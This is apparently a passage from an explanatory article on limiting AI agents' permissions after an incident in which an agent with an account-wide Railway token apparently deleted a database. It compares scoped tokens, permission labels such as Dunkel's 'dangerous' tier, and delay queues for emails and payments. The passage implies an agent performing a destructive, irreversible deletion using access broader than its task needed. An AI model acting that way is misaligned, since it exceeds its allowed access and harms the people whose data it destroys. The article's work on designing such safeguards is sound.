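Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but its setup process made it easy to create a token for the whole account. A narrower token might have stopped the agent, but it would not have helped if the agent's task had involved the same database.

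Labels that only separate reading from writing are also too coarse here. ToolPro would label both `volumeDelete` and adding a comment as `WRITE`. Dunkel's format has four levels, `read`, `write`, `admin` and `dangerous`, the last for destructive or irreversible operations. But a label has no effect unless the company's permission system acts on it. Dunkel also leaves open what should happen when a tool marked `read` calls one marked `dangerous`.

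Railway can keep a deleted database for 48 hours at little cost. An email or a payment is much harder to take back. The shop could hold each email or payment in a queue for an hour so that someone can cancel it, but customers would wait an hour longer for every correct refund.
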